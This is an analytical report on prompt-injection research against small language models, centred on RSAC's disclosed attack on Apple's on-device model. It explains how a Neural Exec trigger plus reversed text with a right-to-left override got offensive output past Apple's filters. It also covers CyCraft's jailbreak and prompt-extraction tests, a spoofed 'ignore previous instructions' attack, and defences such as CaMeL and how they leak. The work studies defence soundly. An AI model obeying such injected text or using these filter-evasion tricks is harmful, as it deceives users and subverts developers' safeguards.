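The white-box tests described here used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The smallest model Gong and colleagues tested was Qwen3-4B. In their main comparison, they report only handwritten attacks on it, some with imitation markers. None of these experiments used a model of about 3 billion parameters, a size that can run on a phone.

The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that a defence may not work equally well on every model. With Meta SecAlign's training, attacks with imitation markers succeeded on 89.4% of MMLU questions for Qwen3-4B and 24% for Llama 3.1. On InjecAgent, a test with tools such as email, the rates were 68.2% and 6.4%. LocalAlign reduced Qwen3-4B's rates to 9.1% on MMLU and 15.7% on InjecAgent.

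Size may not be the reason, since the two models come from different families. Gong and colleagues also trained the Qwen version themselves but used the Llama version released by Meta SecAlign's developers. On HotpotQA and Qasper, Qwen3-4B was harder to attack than the Llama model, with or without a defence.

Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how well SecAlign's protection survives additional fine-tuning, which matters to developers who want to adapt a protected model to their own app.

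## October 2025 to April 2026: the attack on Apple's on-device model

On 15 October 2025, RSAC, which hosts the security conference of the same name, told Apple it had found a way to make the language model on Apple's phones and computers produce text that Apple's filters normally block. The attack combined a Neural Exec trigger with text written backwards, and it worked on 76 of 100 test prompts. Pasquini and colleagues had tested Neural Exec in 2024 on open models without filters, whereas Apple's operating system checked both the model's input and its output.

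### The model and its guardrails

The target is a small model that runs on the user's device. Apple announced it in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, alongside a larger model that runs on Apple's servers. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for developers, says the model has about 3 billion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for models like the one behind ChatGPT. In the talk, Apple recommends the model for summarising, classifying and rewriting text, and advises against relying on it for arithmetic, code or facts. Apple's own writing tools use the same model.

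In 2025, Apple opened the model to other companies' apps through the Foundation Models framework, a set of functions that an app calls to send text to the model and get an answer. Developers don't need to run a server or supply their own model. But if attackers find a weakness in the model, they can try it on every app that uses the framework. Many of those apps will summarise or rewrite text that came from someone other than the user, and an attacker can put instructions for the model in that text, which is called indirect prompt injection.

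The model's first protection is its training. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning. An app can give the model instructions, which are the developer's standing rules, and prompts, which are the individual requests that follow. Apple trained the model to obey instructions over prompts, much as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer above the user. In the talk, Apple tells developers to keep untrusted text out of the instructions and admits that carefully written safety instructions are "not bulletproof". The talk covers the risk from what users might type, but not from commands hidden in a web page or an email.

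The second protection is a pair of filters, and Apple uses the word "guardrails" only for these. The input filter checks the instructions, the prompts and any tool calls for harmful content. The output filter checks the model's answer, and Apple says it should catch harmful answers even when someone has written a prompt to get past the input filter. If either filter finds harmful content, the app receives an error instead of an answer.

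Apple compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a problem gets through only where the holes line up. The protection depends on whether the layers have different weaknesses. Suppose each of two filters misses 10 out of 100 harmful strings. If the misses are unrelated, about one string in 100 gets past both filters. If both filters miss the same ten strings, all ten get through, and an attacker who knows what those ten have in common can succeed almost every time.

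Apple doesn't publish details of how the filters work, and RSAC attacked them without being certain how Apple had arranged them, according to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*. RSAC inferred that the input filter runs first, then the model, then the output filter, all within one call that an app can't split up. RSAC found no way to reach the model without going through both filters.

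### Earlier tests by outsiders

The Decoder reported an earlier prompt injection attack on Apple Intelligence in a test version of macOS 15.1, from before Apple opened the model to other companies' apps. The tester wrote text that appeared to end the user's message, added a new system prompt telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and then made it answer. After the tester experimented with this, Apple Intelligence gave information that the tester hadn't asked for. The Decoder credited Apple with making this harder than in many other chat systems.

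CyCraft describes its June 2025 paper, *A First Look*, as the first systematic comparison of Apple's model with others. It ran the tests on the first beta of macOS 26, within weeks of Apple opening the model to developers. CyCraft is a Taiwanese company that sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI security, although its verdict on Apple's model was mostly favourable. It tested the model together with its filters and used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge most of the results.

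CyCraft ran three tests. The injection test used 196 prompts meant to override a safety rule in the system prompt. The jailbreak test used 2,280 requests for content that the model should refuse. The third test used 300 prompts meant to make the model reveal its system prompt, and CyCraft scored it by how much of the system prompt appeared in the answers. Higher scores are better for the defender in all three tests.

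| Model | Injections blocked | Jailbreak score | Prompt extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 70.4% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.5% | 95.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | not reported | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 92.9% | 44.1% |

Apple's model did far better against jailbreaks than against injections, which is consistent with filters built to find harmful content. CyCraft observed that the filters stopped most of the jailbreak prompts before the model produced any answer, and it counted each resulting error as a perfect score. CyCraft doesn't mention filters around the other models, so the jailbreak column may compare Apple's whole system with models on their own.

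About 58 of the 196 injections succeeded against Apple's model. Its lead over GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen3-4B was about two prompts, which is too few to be meaningful. CyCraft put the attacks in the user's own request, so they weren't indirect prompt injections, but they show that handwritten text could often override a developer's rules in that early version of the model.

CyCraft also tried Apple's advice to put important words in capitals. It had GPT-4o mini rewrite the safety rules this way, and the share of injections Apple's model resisted rose by 5.6 percentage points, or 11 prompts.

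In a final test, CyCraft started from 50 harmful requests in AdvBench and had an attacking language model repeatedly rewrite each one based on the answers it got. Apple's system blocked or refused most of the rewritten requests, but 13 produced technical detail that an attacker could plausibly use. Those 13 looked like academic or security research. This was an early sign that the filters respond to how a request looks, so rewording it could be enough to get past them.

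### The trigger

RSAC considered an app that uses Apple's model to process emails, web pages or PDF documents. The attacker controls part of that text and wants the app to produce output that Apple's filters would normally block. The attacker must make the model abandon the app's task and get the harmful text past both filters.

RSAC solved the first problem with a Neural Exec trigger, a learned prefix and suffix around the payload. Dario Pasquini, one of the method's three inventors, worked at RSAC at the time. In one of RSAC's examples, an app uses the model to summarise a web page that contains a hidden payload about healthier eating, and the model follows the payload instead.

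The trigger looks like gibberish, but the filters didn't stop it in at least 76 of the 100 trials. A perplexity filter might have stopped it, since earlier ones caught most of GCG's strings. Apple says its filters look for harmful content, and a jumble of word fragments and punctuation isn't harmful in that sense.

### What the filters read and what the user sees

RSAC solved the second problem with Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. Devices store Unicode text in one order, then work out how to arrange it on the screen. Because a message may contain both English, which runs from left to right, and Arabic, which runs from right to left, Unicode includes invisible characters that control direction. One of them, the right-to-left override, makes the device display the characters after it from right to left, whatever their language.

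If someone stores an English phrase backwards and puts this character in front of it, the device reverses it again for display. The reader sees normal English, while software that inspects the stored characters finds the phrase spelled backwards. Here is what each part of the system works with if "rude phrase" stands for text that the filters would block:

| Part of the system | Ordinary text | Reversed text with the control character |
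|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Reads "rude phrase" and stops the call | Reads "esarhp edur" and lets it through |
| Model | Never runs | Copies "esarhp edur" into its answer |
| Output filter | Has nothing to check | Reads "esarhp edur" and lets it through |
| User's screen | Shows an error, or nothing | Shows "rude phrase" |

The filters failed because both checked the stored characters, which differed from the text the user would read. The second filter therefore gave little extra protection against a disguise that worked on the first.

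The last step depends on the app. The model only outputs characters and the device arranges them, so if the app removes the control character before showing the answer, the user sees backwards text. RSAC acknowledges this in its technical post, writing that the text appears normally unless someone intentionally prevents it, but its shorter post for general readers, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, describes the trick as making the model itself render the text correctly.

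In RSAC's attack, the user sees the harmful text, and only the words that the model has to repeat are reversed, not the instruction itself. Some press coverage got this wrong. Lautier wrote in *Apple Intelligence*, a French news report, that the user sees a harmless string while the model receives a reversed one that hides the malicious instruction.

Attackers have used this control character to fool security software for years, and RSAC expressed surprise in its technical post that the character still worked against Apple's filters.

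### Why the attack needed both parts

The trigger can't get a plainly worded insult past the filters. It may get the model to obey, but the insult appears in both the attacker's text, where the input filter can detect it, and the model's answer, where the output filter can detect it. RSAC writes that this version of the attack would fail.

Reversed text doesn't make the model abandon its task either. If an app asks the model to correct a document's spelling, a backwards phrase there is just more text to correct, which the model might leave alone, try to fix or drop. The attacker needs something that makes the model treat the request to repeat the phrase as its new task.

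| What the attacker plants | Expected result | RSAC's published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, no trigger | The input filter stops the call | None |
| Harmful text with the trigger | One of the filters stops the call | None |
| Reversed text, no trigger | The model probably keeps to the app's task | None |
| Reversed text with the trigger | The user sees the harmful text | 76% |

Reversing the text also helps the attack get past the model's safety training, which the search for a Neural Exec trigger doesn't try to overcome. The model has less reason to refuse a request to repeat oddly ordered letters than a request to repeat an insult. RSAC reports that reversal got past both the input filter and the model's own guardrails with high probability.

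An attacker needs both parts only when the payload or the answer contains something the filters look for. If the payload only asks for a product recommendation or a new contact, the trigger alone may be enough. RSAC didn't publish a test of this simpler attack, though it could be more useful to a criminal.

Reversed text is also a poor fit for many of those other attacks, because the disguise works best when the harm comes from a person reading the text. If the model outputs a fake bank's web address backwards, the address looks right on the screen, but the stored characters are still in the wrong order. An app that turns web addresses into clickable links reads the stored characters, so it probably wouldn't recognise this one. A tool that received a backwards name or number would store it backwards.

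### The test

To build each test prompt, RSAC drew one item at random from each of three pools:

- system prompts that set an ordinary task, such as changing a text to American spelling and punctuation;
- harmful strings, written by hand, that the attack would try to make the model output;
- paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, to stand in for honest text.

The researchers reversed the harmful string, placed it in a payload with the trigger around it, and inserted the result in the Wikipedia text. They then sent the whole prompt to the model through the operating system, as an app would, so it had to pass Apple's real filters. In RSAC's published example, the harmful string was an insult containing a swear word.

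The attack succeeded on 76% of 100 random prompts. If each prompt is an independent trial, the true rate for such prompts could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. Because the prompts combined tasks and passages at random, the trigger probably did not depend on a single task or passage. This supports the claim that it works in different surrounding prompts, at least for simple tasks.

The payloads varied less. Each seems to have been an instruction to output a given string, so the test covered many strings but only one kind of instruction. The evidence that an attacker can use any payload comes mostly from the 2024 tests on other models.

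RSAC also tested a single model and inserted the attack directly into the prompt. In a real app, the software might shorten the document, split it into chunks or remove invisible characters first. The 76% therefore applies to attacks that reach the model intact. The same is true of the 91% average from 2024, though the payloads in those tests were mostly harmless and faced no filters.

Apple tried to make the model rank instructions above prompts. If RSAC passed its system prompts to the model as instructions, as the term "system prompt" suggests, then lower-ranked text overrode them at least 76% of the time. CyCraft's injections overrode instructions about 30% of the time on the earlier beta, but they had different goals and CyCraft judged success differently.

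### What the 76% leaves open

Every success needed both parts of the attack to work, so each part must have worked in at least 76 of the 100 trials. The overall rate is

P(success) = P(trigger works) × P(text gets through | trigger works)

where the second factor is the share of cases in which the filters and safety training let the reversed text through, once the model has accepted the payload. Very different combinations give the same product. The trigger might work every time and the disguise 76% of the time, or the other way round. If the trigger worked 80% of the time, the disguise would have to work in 95% of the remaining cases.

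These combinations would suggest different fixes. If the trigger caused most of the 24 failures, the model's training already provided some resistance, and improving it might help. If the filters caught many of the reversed strings, they could already detect some disguised text. RSAC doesn't give results for each part or say how the failures happened. A small model might also have obeyed the payload but copied the reversed string incorrectly, which would be neither a refusal nor a block.

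The most important missing comparison is with a handwritten trigger. The test shows that a learned trigger was sufficient, but not that the attack needed one. Handwritten text had already overridden instructions in the attack that The Decoder reported and in many of CyCraft's tests. If a plain request to ignore the previous instructions had worked 70% of the time with reversed text, the Neural Exec trigger would have added little, whereas a 10% success rate would have made the trigger essential. In 2024, the learned triggers were at least twice as successful as the best handwritten ones, so an advantage on Apple's model is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

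RSAC also doesn't say how many strings and system prompts the pools contained. If there were only ten harmful strings, for example, each would appear about ten times in the test, and a few easy ones could raise the success rate. The posts don't explain who or what judged whether an attempt had succeeded, but this matters less than in most tests, because checking whether a particular string appears in the answer takes little judgement. RSAC calls 76% an "average" success rate, which might mean that it tried some prompts more than once.

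The evidence consists of two blog posts, and an inventor of Neural Exec contributed to both. Repeating the test would require the trigger, the three pools, and a device running a pre-fix operating system.

### Access to the weights

A Neural Exec search needs gradients, which require white-box access to the model. RSAC writes that, as far as it knows, users and apps can't directly read the weights of Apple's on-device model. The posts don't explain how the researchers still found a trigger for that model.

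However, Apple gave developers a version of the model they could run themselves. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for teaching the model specialised skills. The developer trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones, which stay fixed. The toolkit includes "model assets" that match a particular version of the system model. One of the first steps is to load the base model and generate text with it, on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors.

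Training an adapter like this requires running the base model and computing gradients through it, so the toolkit must contain the base model's weights in a form that allows this. Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms could download the toolkit. RSAC's statement may well be correct for the copy inside the operating system, but these developers could get a matching model outside it.

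That doesn't establish that RSAC used the toolkit, which neither post mentions. The researchers could also have computed a trigger on a different open model and found that it transferred, or searched using only the answers that Apple's model returned. Each possibility would mean something different for other on-device models:

- If the trigger came from the toolkit, hiding the weights inside the operating system gave little protection, because the company had released them in another form.
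- If it came from a different model, Neural Exec triggers transfer better than the 2024 tests suggested.
- If it came from answers alone, an attacker can find a universal trigger for a phone's model without any weights.

The toolkit's model may also be an imperfect substitute for the one on the phone, which the talk describes as compressed to fit there. The toolkit page doesn't say whether the two give exactly the same answers, so a trigger computed on one might work less well on the other. Apple says the toolkit's last release doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems.

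### From an insult to health data

In its test, RSAC made the model produce offensive text. This is unpleasant for the user and embarrassing for the app's developer, but it doesn't give the attacker access to anything. In its post for general readers, RSAC also warns that an attacker might be able to reach all of a user's fitness and health data in the SmartGym app, or the family videos they edited in VLLO. The posts don't describe a test on either app.

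To steal health data this way, an attacker would also need an app that gives the model text the attacker can influence, such as a web page or a shared document, along with the health data or a tool that can fetch it. The attacker would then need a way to get the data out, such as a tool that sends messages. If an app only asks the model for a summary and shows it to the user, a hijacked model can put false or offensive words in the summary, but it can't send the user's records anywhere.

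RSAC's technical post makes the narrower claim that the damage depends on what data and functions the developer has opened to the model, and on any other defences in the app. The shorter post also says that attackers could potentially hijack the operating system itself. Nothing in the test supports this. The researchers called the model as any app can and read its answer, and they don't report gaining control over any other part of the system.

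Creating a false contact would be a more serious demonstration than producing an insult, because it would change something on the device. According to Lautier, the researchers warned that the method could create fake contacts. RSAC's two posts don't describe a test of this, and the 76% doesn't cover it. Such a test would have to show that the model chose the right tool and filled in the name and number correctly, which is a different task from repeating a string.

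It is still plausible that the attack could make Apple's model misuse tools as well as produce offensive text. Apple's framework lets the model call tools, and in Johnson and colleagues' experiments, a universal trigger made a browsing agent carry out a chosen action on most attempts. But those triggers targeted one exact action on a different model, so their success rate can't be assumed for Apple's.

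### How many people were exposed

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* describes the figure as the number of users who had installed such apps.

RSAC had no data on how many people used these apps, so it estimated the number from App Store reviews. It took the apps that Apple had named as using the on-device model by September 2025 and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review. It then estimated what share of the downloads was recent enough to include the new features.

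Suppose these apps had 10,000 reviews in total. If 5% of customers write a review, the apps had 200,000 downloads, and if 0.5% do, they had 2 million. If half of those downloads were recent enough, the estimate is 100,000 to 1 million. These inputs are invented, but they show that the tenfold range in the published estimate matches the tenfold range in the assumed share of customers who write reviews.

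The estimate leaves out apps that Apple hadn't named and any that started using the model after September 2025, and it may count people twice if they use two of the apps. More importantly, RSAC doesn't say whether it checked that each app passes outside text to the model. A fitness app that sends the model only the user's own workouts is much harder to attack from a web page. The estimate is therefore closer to the number of people who had an app that used the model than to the number an attacker could have reached.

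RSAC also estimated that people owned at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025. It based this on the roughly 247 million iPhones that Apple shipped that year, most of which could run Apple Intelligence. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these devices had a vulnerable app.

### Disclosure and the fix

RSAC reported the attack through Apple's security research portal on 15 October 2025. RSAC says Apple strengthened the affected systems and released the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC published its two posts on 9 April, and AppleInsider and other outlets covered them that day. Apple's team reviewed the technical post before publication.

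RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users, but it doesn't say how it looked for any. Since the model runs on the user's own device, a security company might not notice an attack that made one person's app display a false summary. RSAC advised people to update as soon as they could. For those on older versions, it suggested little beyond avoiding apps that both use the model and have access to sensitive data.

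Neither post explains what Apple changed. The filters might now remove the control character, or check the text as it will appear on the screen. Either change would stop this disguise, but an attacker could look for another way to hide the words, and payloads that contain nothing offensive might still work because the trigger would be untouched. Apple could instead have trained the model to resist the trigger, in which case a new search might find a different one. RSAC didn't publish a retest with the original attack or a modified one, so its statement that Apple hardened the systems "against this attack" doesn't establish that they resist Neural Exec in general.

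Apple's public records don't settle the matter. Its *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) and *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) list the flaws fixed in those releases and the people who reported them. Neither mentions this attack, the Foundation Models framework or RSAC. Both have entries for Siri, but these concern other problems or only thank people for their help. Apple sometimes adds entries later, and it extended both lists on 11 May 2026, but none of the additions concerned the on-device model.

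## 2025 to 2026: limiting what a hijacked on-device model can do

After a company patches a filter or retrains a model, an attacker can search for a new trigger. Some designers therefore assume that a trigger will sometimes work, and build the software around the model so that a hijacked model can do little harm. This software doesn't have to recognise the trigger, so it works the same way against gibberish and fluent English.

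Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base this approach on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to cause any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models are unlikely to offer reliable protection, so their designs deliberately limit the tasks an agent can do.

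### Deciding the steps before reading the text

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model first plans to read today's calendar and then email the boss's address. The software carries out only those steps. An attacker's calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the model chose both before reading it. The invitation can still change the email's contents.

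Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
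| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reader models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

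Limiting the model to a few tools protects less than fixing its steps in advance. Even if a file assistant can only find and move files, a malicious file could make it search for private documents and move them to a public network drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness but don't measure it. They expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since the content of an email should rarely change which steps the assistant takes. A file assistant would lose more, because the right command may depend on the result of the previous one.

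### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program. If the user asks an app to save the contact details from the latest email, the program might look like this:

```
email = read_latest_email()
details = reader(email, "name and phone number")
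add_contact(details.name, details.phone)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a quarantined model, here called `reader`, which has no tools and can only return values. The privileged model never receives the email, so a trigger in the email can't make it add a line to the program.

The interpreter also labels each value with its source and passes the labels on to anything computed from that value. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending an account balance to an address that came from an email. An attacker can't get around this check by rewording the email.

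*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes CaMeL's claim of provable security. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that no proof covers all the programs CaMeL's privileged model might write, and gives two examples of secrets that leak past the labels.

In simplified form, the first program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, `rich` stays true and unmarked. The program can then use `rich` to decide whether to email a stranger, who learns from the email that the balance is high.

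The second leak is in the loop that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. CaMeL doesn't track labels in this loop, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret, which would take 14 answers for a four-digit PIN.

The policy checks also block legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning the checks on halves the share of banking tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools. One likely reason is that legitimate tasks also depend on outside text. To pay a bill, the agent has to use the account number printed on it, and a strict policy can't distinguish that number from an attacker's.

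Security checks may not have to halve the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues built an agent in a programming language whose security proofs cover every program written in it. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. These results come from the agent's developers and cover one set of tasks.

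Task Shield is less strict and checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.07% of the time with Task Shield, and the agent completed 69.79% of tasks. The check depends on what a request means, so an attacker might get around it with a request that seems to serve the user's goal.

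### An app that reads email and adds contacts

Suppose an app summarises email and can add contacts. An attacker sends an email containing a trigger and a payload. The payload is an instruction for the model to save the attacker's phone number under the name of the user's bank.

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, describes two ways an attacker can misuse a tool through prompt injection. In action poisoning, the model takes an action the user didn't ask for, such as adding a contact when the user only wanted a summary. In data poisoning, the user asked for the action, but the attacker changes its details, such as the phone number.

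If the model has unrestricted access to tools, the app is vulnerable to both. The model can add the false contact while it summarises the email, and not mention this in the summary.

User confirmation means the app shows the name and number and waits for approval before saving them. A user who only asked for a summary has good reason to refuse, but one who asked to save the sender's details expects the question and may not notice a wrong number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions, and that checking details by voice is much harder than on a screen. The app should show the exact values it will save, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description of them.

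In the strictest design, a reader model without tools returns only fixed fields, such as a name, a phone number made of digits, and one of four email categories. Ordinary software adds a contact only when the user presses a button. A payload that hijacks the model can't add a contact by itself, but it can still make the model put the attacker's number in the phone field, because that number is also made of digits.

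The name field is also a risk because it holds free text, where an attacker could store an instruction for a model that reads the contact list later. Apple gives a similar example in which an injection writes the label on a kitchen timer, and the model reads it the next time the user asks for a list of timers. The email app can prevent this by never showing saved names to a model that has tools.

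None of these designs can guarantee a truthful summary. A summary needs free text, so a hijacked reader model can write that the bank has changed its phone number. If the model can only output a category, it can still choose the wrong one, but it can't tell the user to call a number.

| Design | Contact the user didn't ask for | Wrong details in a requested contact | False summary |
|---|---|---|---|
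| Free tool access | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| User confirmation | Only if the user approves it | Only if the user misses the error | Possible |
| Reader with fixed fields | Prevented | Possible | No summary, but the category may be wrong |
| Reader with fixed fields and a summary | Prevented | Possible | Possible |

An attacker can lie to the user in an ordinary email without hijacking the model, but the user may trust the app's summary more than a stranger's message. If the model reads several emails together, one of them can also change what it reports about the others. The app can prevent this by having the model read each email separately, as in the map-reduce pattern.

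### Checking the text that people see

RSAC got offensive words past Apple's filters by writing them backwards and adding an invisible character that made them display correctly. Text normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before a filter checks it, can prevent this.

One defense is to delete the invisible characters that force text to run in a particular direction. The user then sees "esarhp edur" instead of "rude phrase". The software has to clean the model's answer as well as the incoming text, because the model could produce these characters itself. Deleting every direction control would garble some legitimate messages, since people who mix Arabic or Hebrew with English may need some of them to keep words and numbers in the right order. Deleting only overrides, the type of control RSAC used, does less harm because ordinary writing rarely needs them.

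The other is to put the characters in the order the screen will show them, and check that version. The filter then reads "rude phrase" and blocks it. But a filter that reads the displayed characters from left to right would get ordinary Arabic backwards, so it would need to check the stored version too.

Neither method covers other disguises, such as replacing letters with digits or with similar letters from another alphabet. Invisible characters can also carry private data out of an app. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker and uses invisible characters to hide private information in it. Even a user who reads the draft carefully might miss it. Removing these characters from outgoing mail would stop this trick.

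Normalisation also leaves the trigger unchanged, because Neural Exec triggers contain only unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. A plain-English payload, such as a request to add a contact, would pass through unchanged too.

### What changes when the model runs on the device

An on-device model has little room for extra checks. NatashaTheRobot, a developer's newsletter, describes using Apple's model to check what users typed into an app. The model was often wrong, though the test was informal and the newsletter gives no error rate.

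A better checker would need its own memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters occupies about 1.5 GB, so adding a checker of the same size would bring the total to about 3 GB. A small classifier such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 needs less memory, but Ben-Tov and Sharif evaded one version of it with a single string.

The model can also process at most 4,096 tokens in one session, a limit called its context window, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026). The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the prompts and the answers all share this space, according to Apple's *GenerationOptions*. If the instructions and tools take 700 tokens and the answer 400, about 3,000 remain for the email. Detailed safety rules leave less room for the user's text, while a 20-token trigger and a 30-token payload fit easily. But the limit also reduces how much outside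 text the model can process at once, and therefore how many documents one injection can affect.

An attacker can test prompts in private. *Apple Foundation Models*, a developer's guide, explains that the model works offline and that Apple doesn't charge for using it. At three seconds per attempt, an attacker could try 28,800 prompts a day on one device, with no server to detect or block them. The attacker can also see which attempts failed from the filters' errors. Outside researchers can do the same, which helped CyCraft and RSAC test the model without Apple's permission.

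A successful trigger could then work on many phones, because apps share the model built into the operating system. Apple is unlikely to see such attacks, since the text stays on the device, and it doesn't automatically see the filters' mistakes either. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee asks developers to send in harmless prompts the filters blocked, to help find blind spots.

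Moving the model to Apple's servers wouldn't necessarily help Apple monitor attacks. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs a larger model with a context window of 32,000 tokens. In *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session with its engineers, Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see the data people send there. This protects users' privacy but prevents Apple from checking the data for attacks.

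Keeping data on the device also improves security, because no company server holds a copy that someone could steal. But a hijacked model could still send the data out through a tool. The benefit also disappears if a developer switches to an outside company's cloud model, which iOS 27 allows through the same framework.

Fixes arrive with operating system updates. They protect every app that uses the model, without any work by the apps' developers, but people who don't update keep the old version. RSAC says iOS 26.4 contained the protections against its attack. According to Apple's change log, that release also included a new version of the model, so a trigger computed on the old model might fail on the new one even if Apple hadn't trained it to resist triggers. In the log, Apple describes the model as better at following instructions and the filters as less likely to block harmless text, but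 doesn't mention prompt injection.

### Apple's controls for developers in iOS 27

In June 2026, Apple announced a version of Siri that can act across apps. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that this Siri has what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Apple's security talk broadens the third part to include any action with side effects, so an app that can only add contacts is also at risk.

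The talk describes indirect prompt injection as an active area of research and recommends starting with protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. In iOS 27, an app can set a tool calling mode for each request. Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* lists three: the model may call tools, must call at least one, or can't call any. An email app could block tool calls when it requests a summary, so a payload asking for a contact could affect only the summary. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, an app can also change the model's tools during a session. It could therefore remove the contacts tool before the model reads an email. By default, though, the model decides whether to call a tool, so developers have to know about the risk and choose a safer setting.

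Developers can also add code that runs after the model requests a tool but before the tool starts. If this code reports an error, the tool doesn't run. In Apple's example, an app asks the user to confirm before it orders tea. The sample code checks for that one tool by name and lets all others run, so a developer who copies it and later adds another risky tool would have to add that tool to the check.

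Apple suggests spotlighting, which means putting tags around text from outside to tell the model that it is untrusted. It warns that an attacker may write an injection that counteracts the tags. For instance, if the attacker guesses the closing tag and includes a copy, any text after the copy may seem to be outside the untrusted part. The app can delete such copies first, as StruQ's front end does, but the model might still follow an instruction inside the tags.

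Redaction gives stronger protection for private data. The app replaces an address or account number with a placeholder before the model reads the text, so a hijacked model can't reveal the real value. Redaction can't protect a value that the model needs for its task.

When Siri chooses an action in another company's app, the system estimates the risk and may ask the user to confirm. Deleting photos counts as high risk, while setting a timer may need confirmation only in some situations. Some actions also require unlocking the phone, which protects against a thief but not against a malicious email that the owner opens. The talk gives no test results for any of these measures.

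### False alarms and what developers do about them

Apple's content filters have frustrated developers since the first test versions. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reports that the filters rejected news articles that mentioned a death. Another, who was building a camping assistant, got errors on more than half of prompts, including some about purifying water. One test version blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed questions about the capitals of fictional countries. The next version fixed this.

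The Apple employee suggested a permissive setting for summaries of material such as news articles and described it as turning the guardrails off, though the model itself may still refuse. Apps that summarise outside text are also the most exposed to indirect prompt injection. In an app with this setting, an attacker might not need to disguise offensive words as RSAC did.

The permissive setting doesn't apply to guided generation, the feature that makes the model fill in fixed fields, so developers who choose this safer output format also get the stricter filters. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer testing iOS 27 describes a snooker app that fails when someone asks about the player Judd Trump. With the permissive setting, the app works for plain text but still fails for fixed fields.

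Updates can also change how often requests fail. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, one developer writes that the refusal rate for fixed-field requests rose from almost zero to about 30% after iOS 26.4. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another reports that previously working requests began to fail around iOS 26.5. Both reports come from developers who had problems, so they don't show how common false alarms are, or whether Apple's response to RSAC caused the change in 26.4.

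Some workarounds for refusals may also help attackers. The developer with the 30% refusal rate retried each refused request with slightly more randomness, and about 80% of them then succeeded, which would reduce failures from 30% to about 6%. But an app that retries automatically also gives a blocked attack another chance.

The snooker developer suggests a safer workaround, in which the model returns only a display type and a player's ID number, and ordinary software looks up the name. This would keep the name out of the model's answer and leave an attacker less free text to manipulate. But the filter could still block the request because the user's question contains the name.
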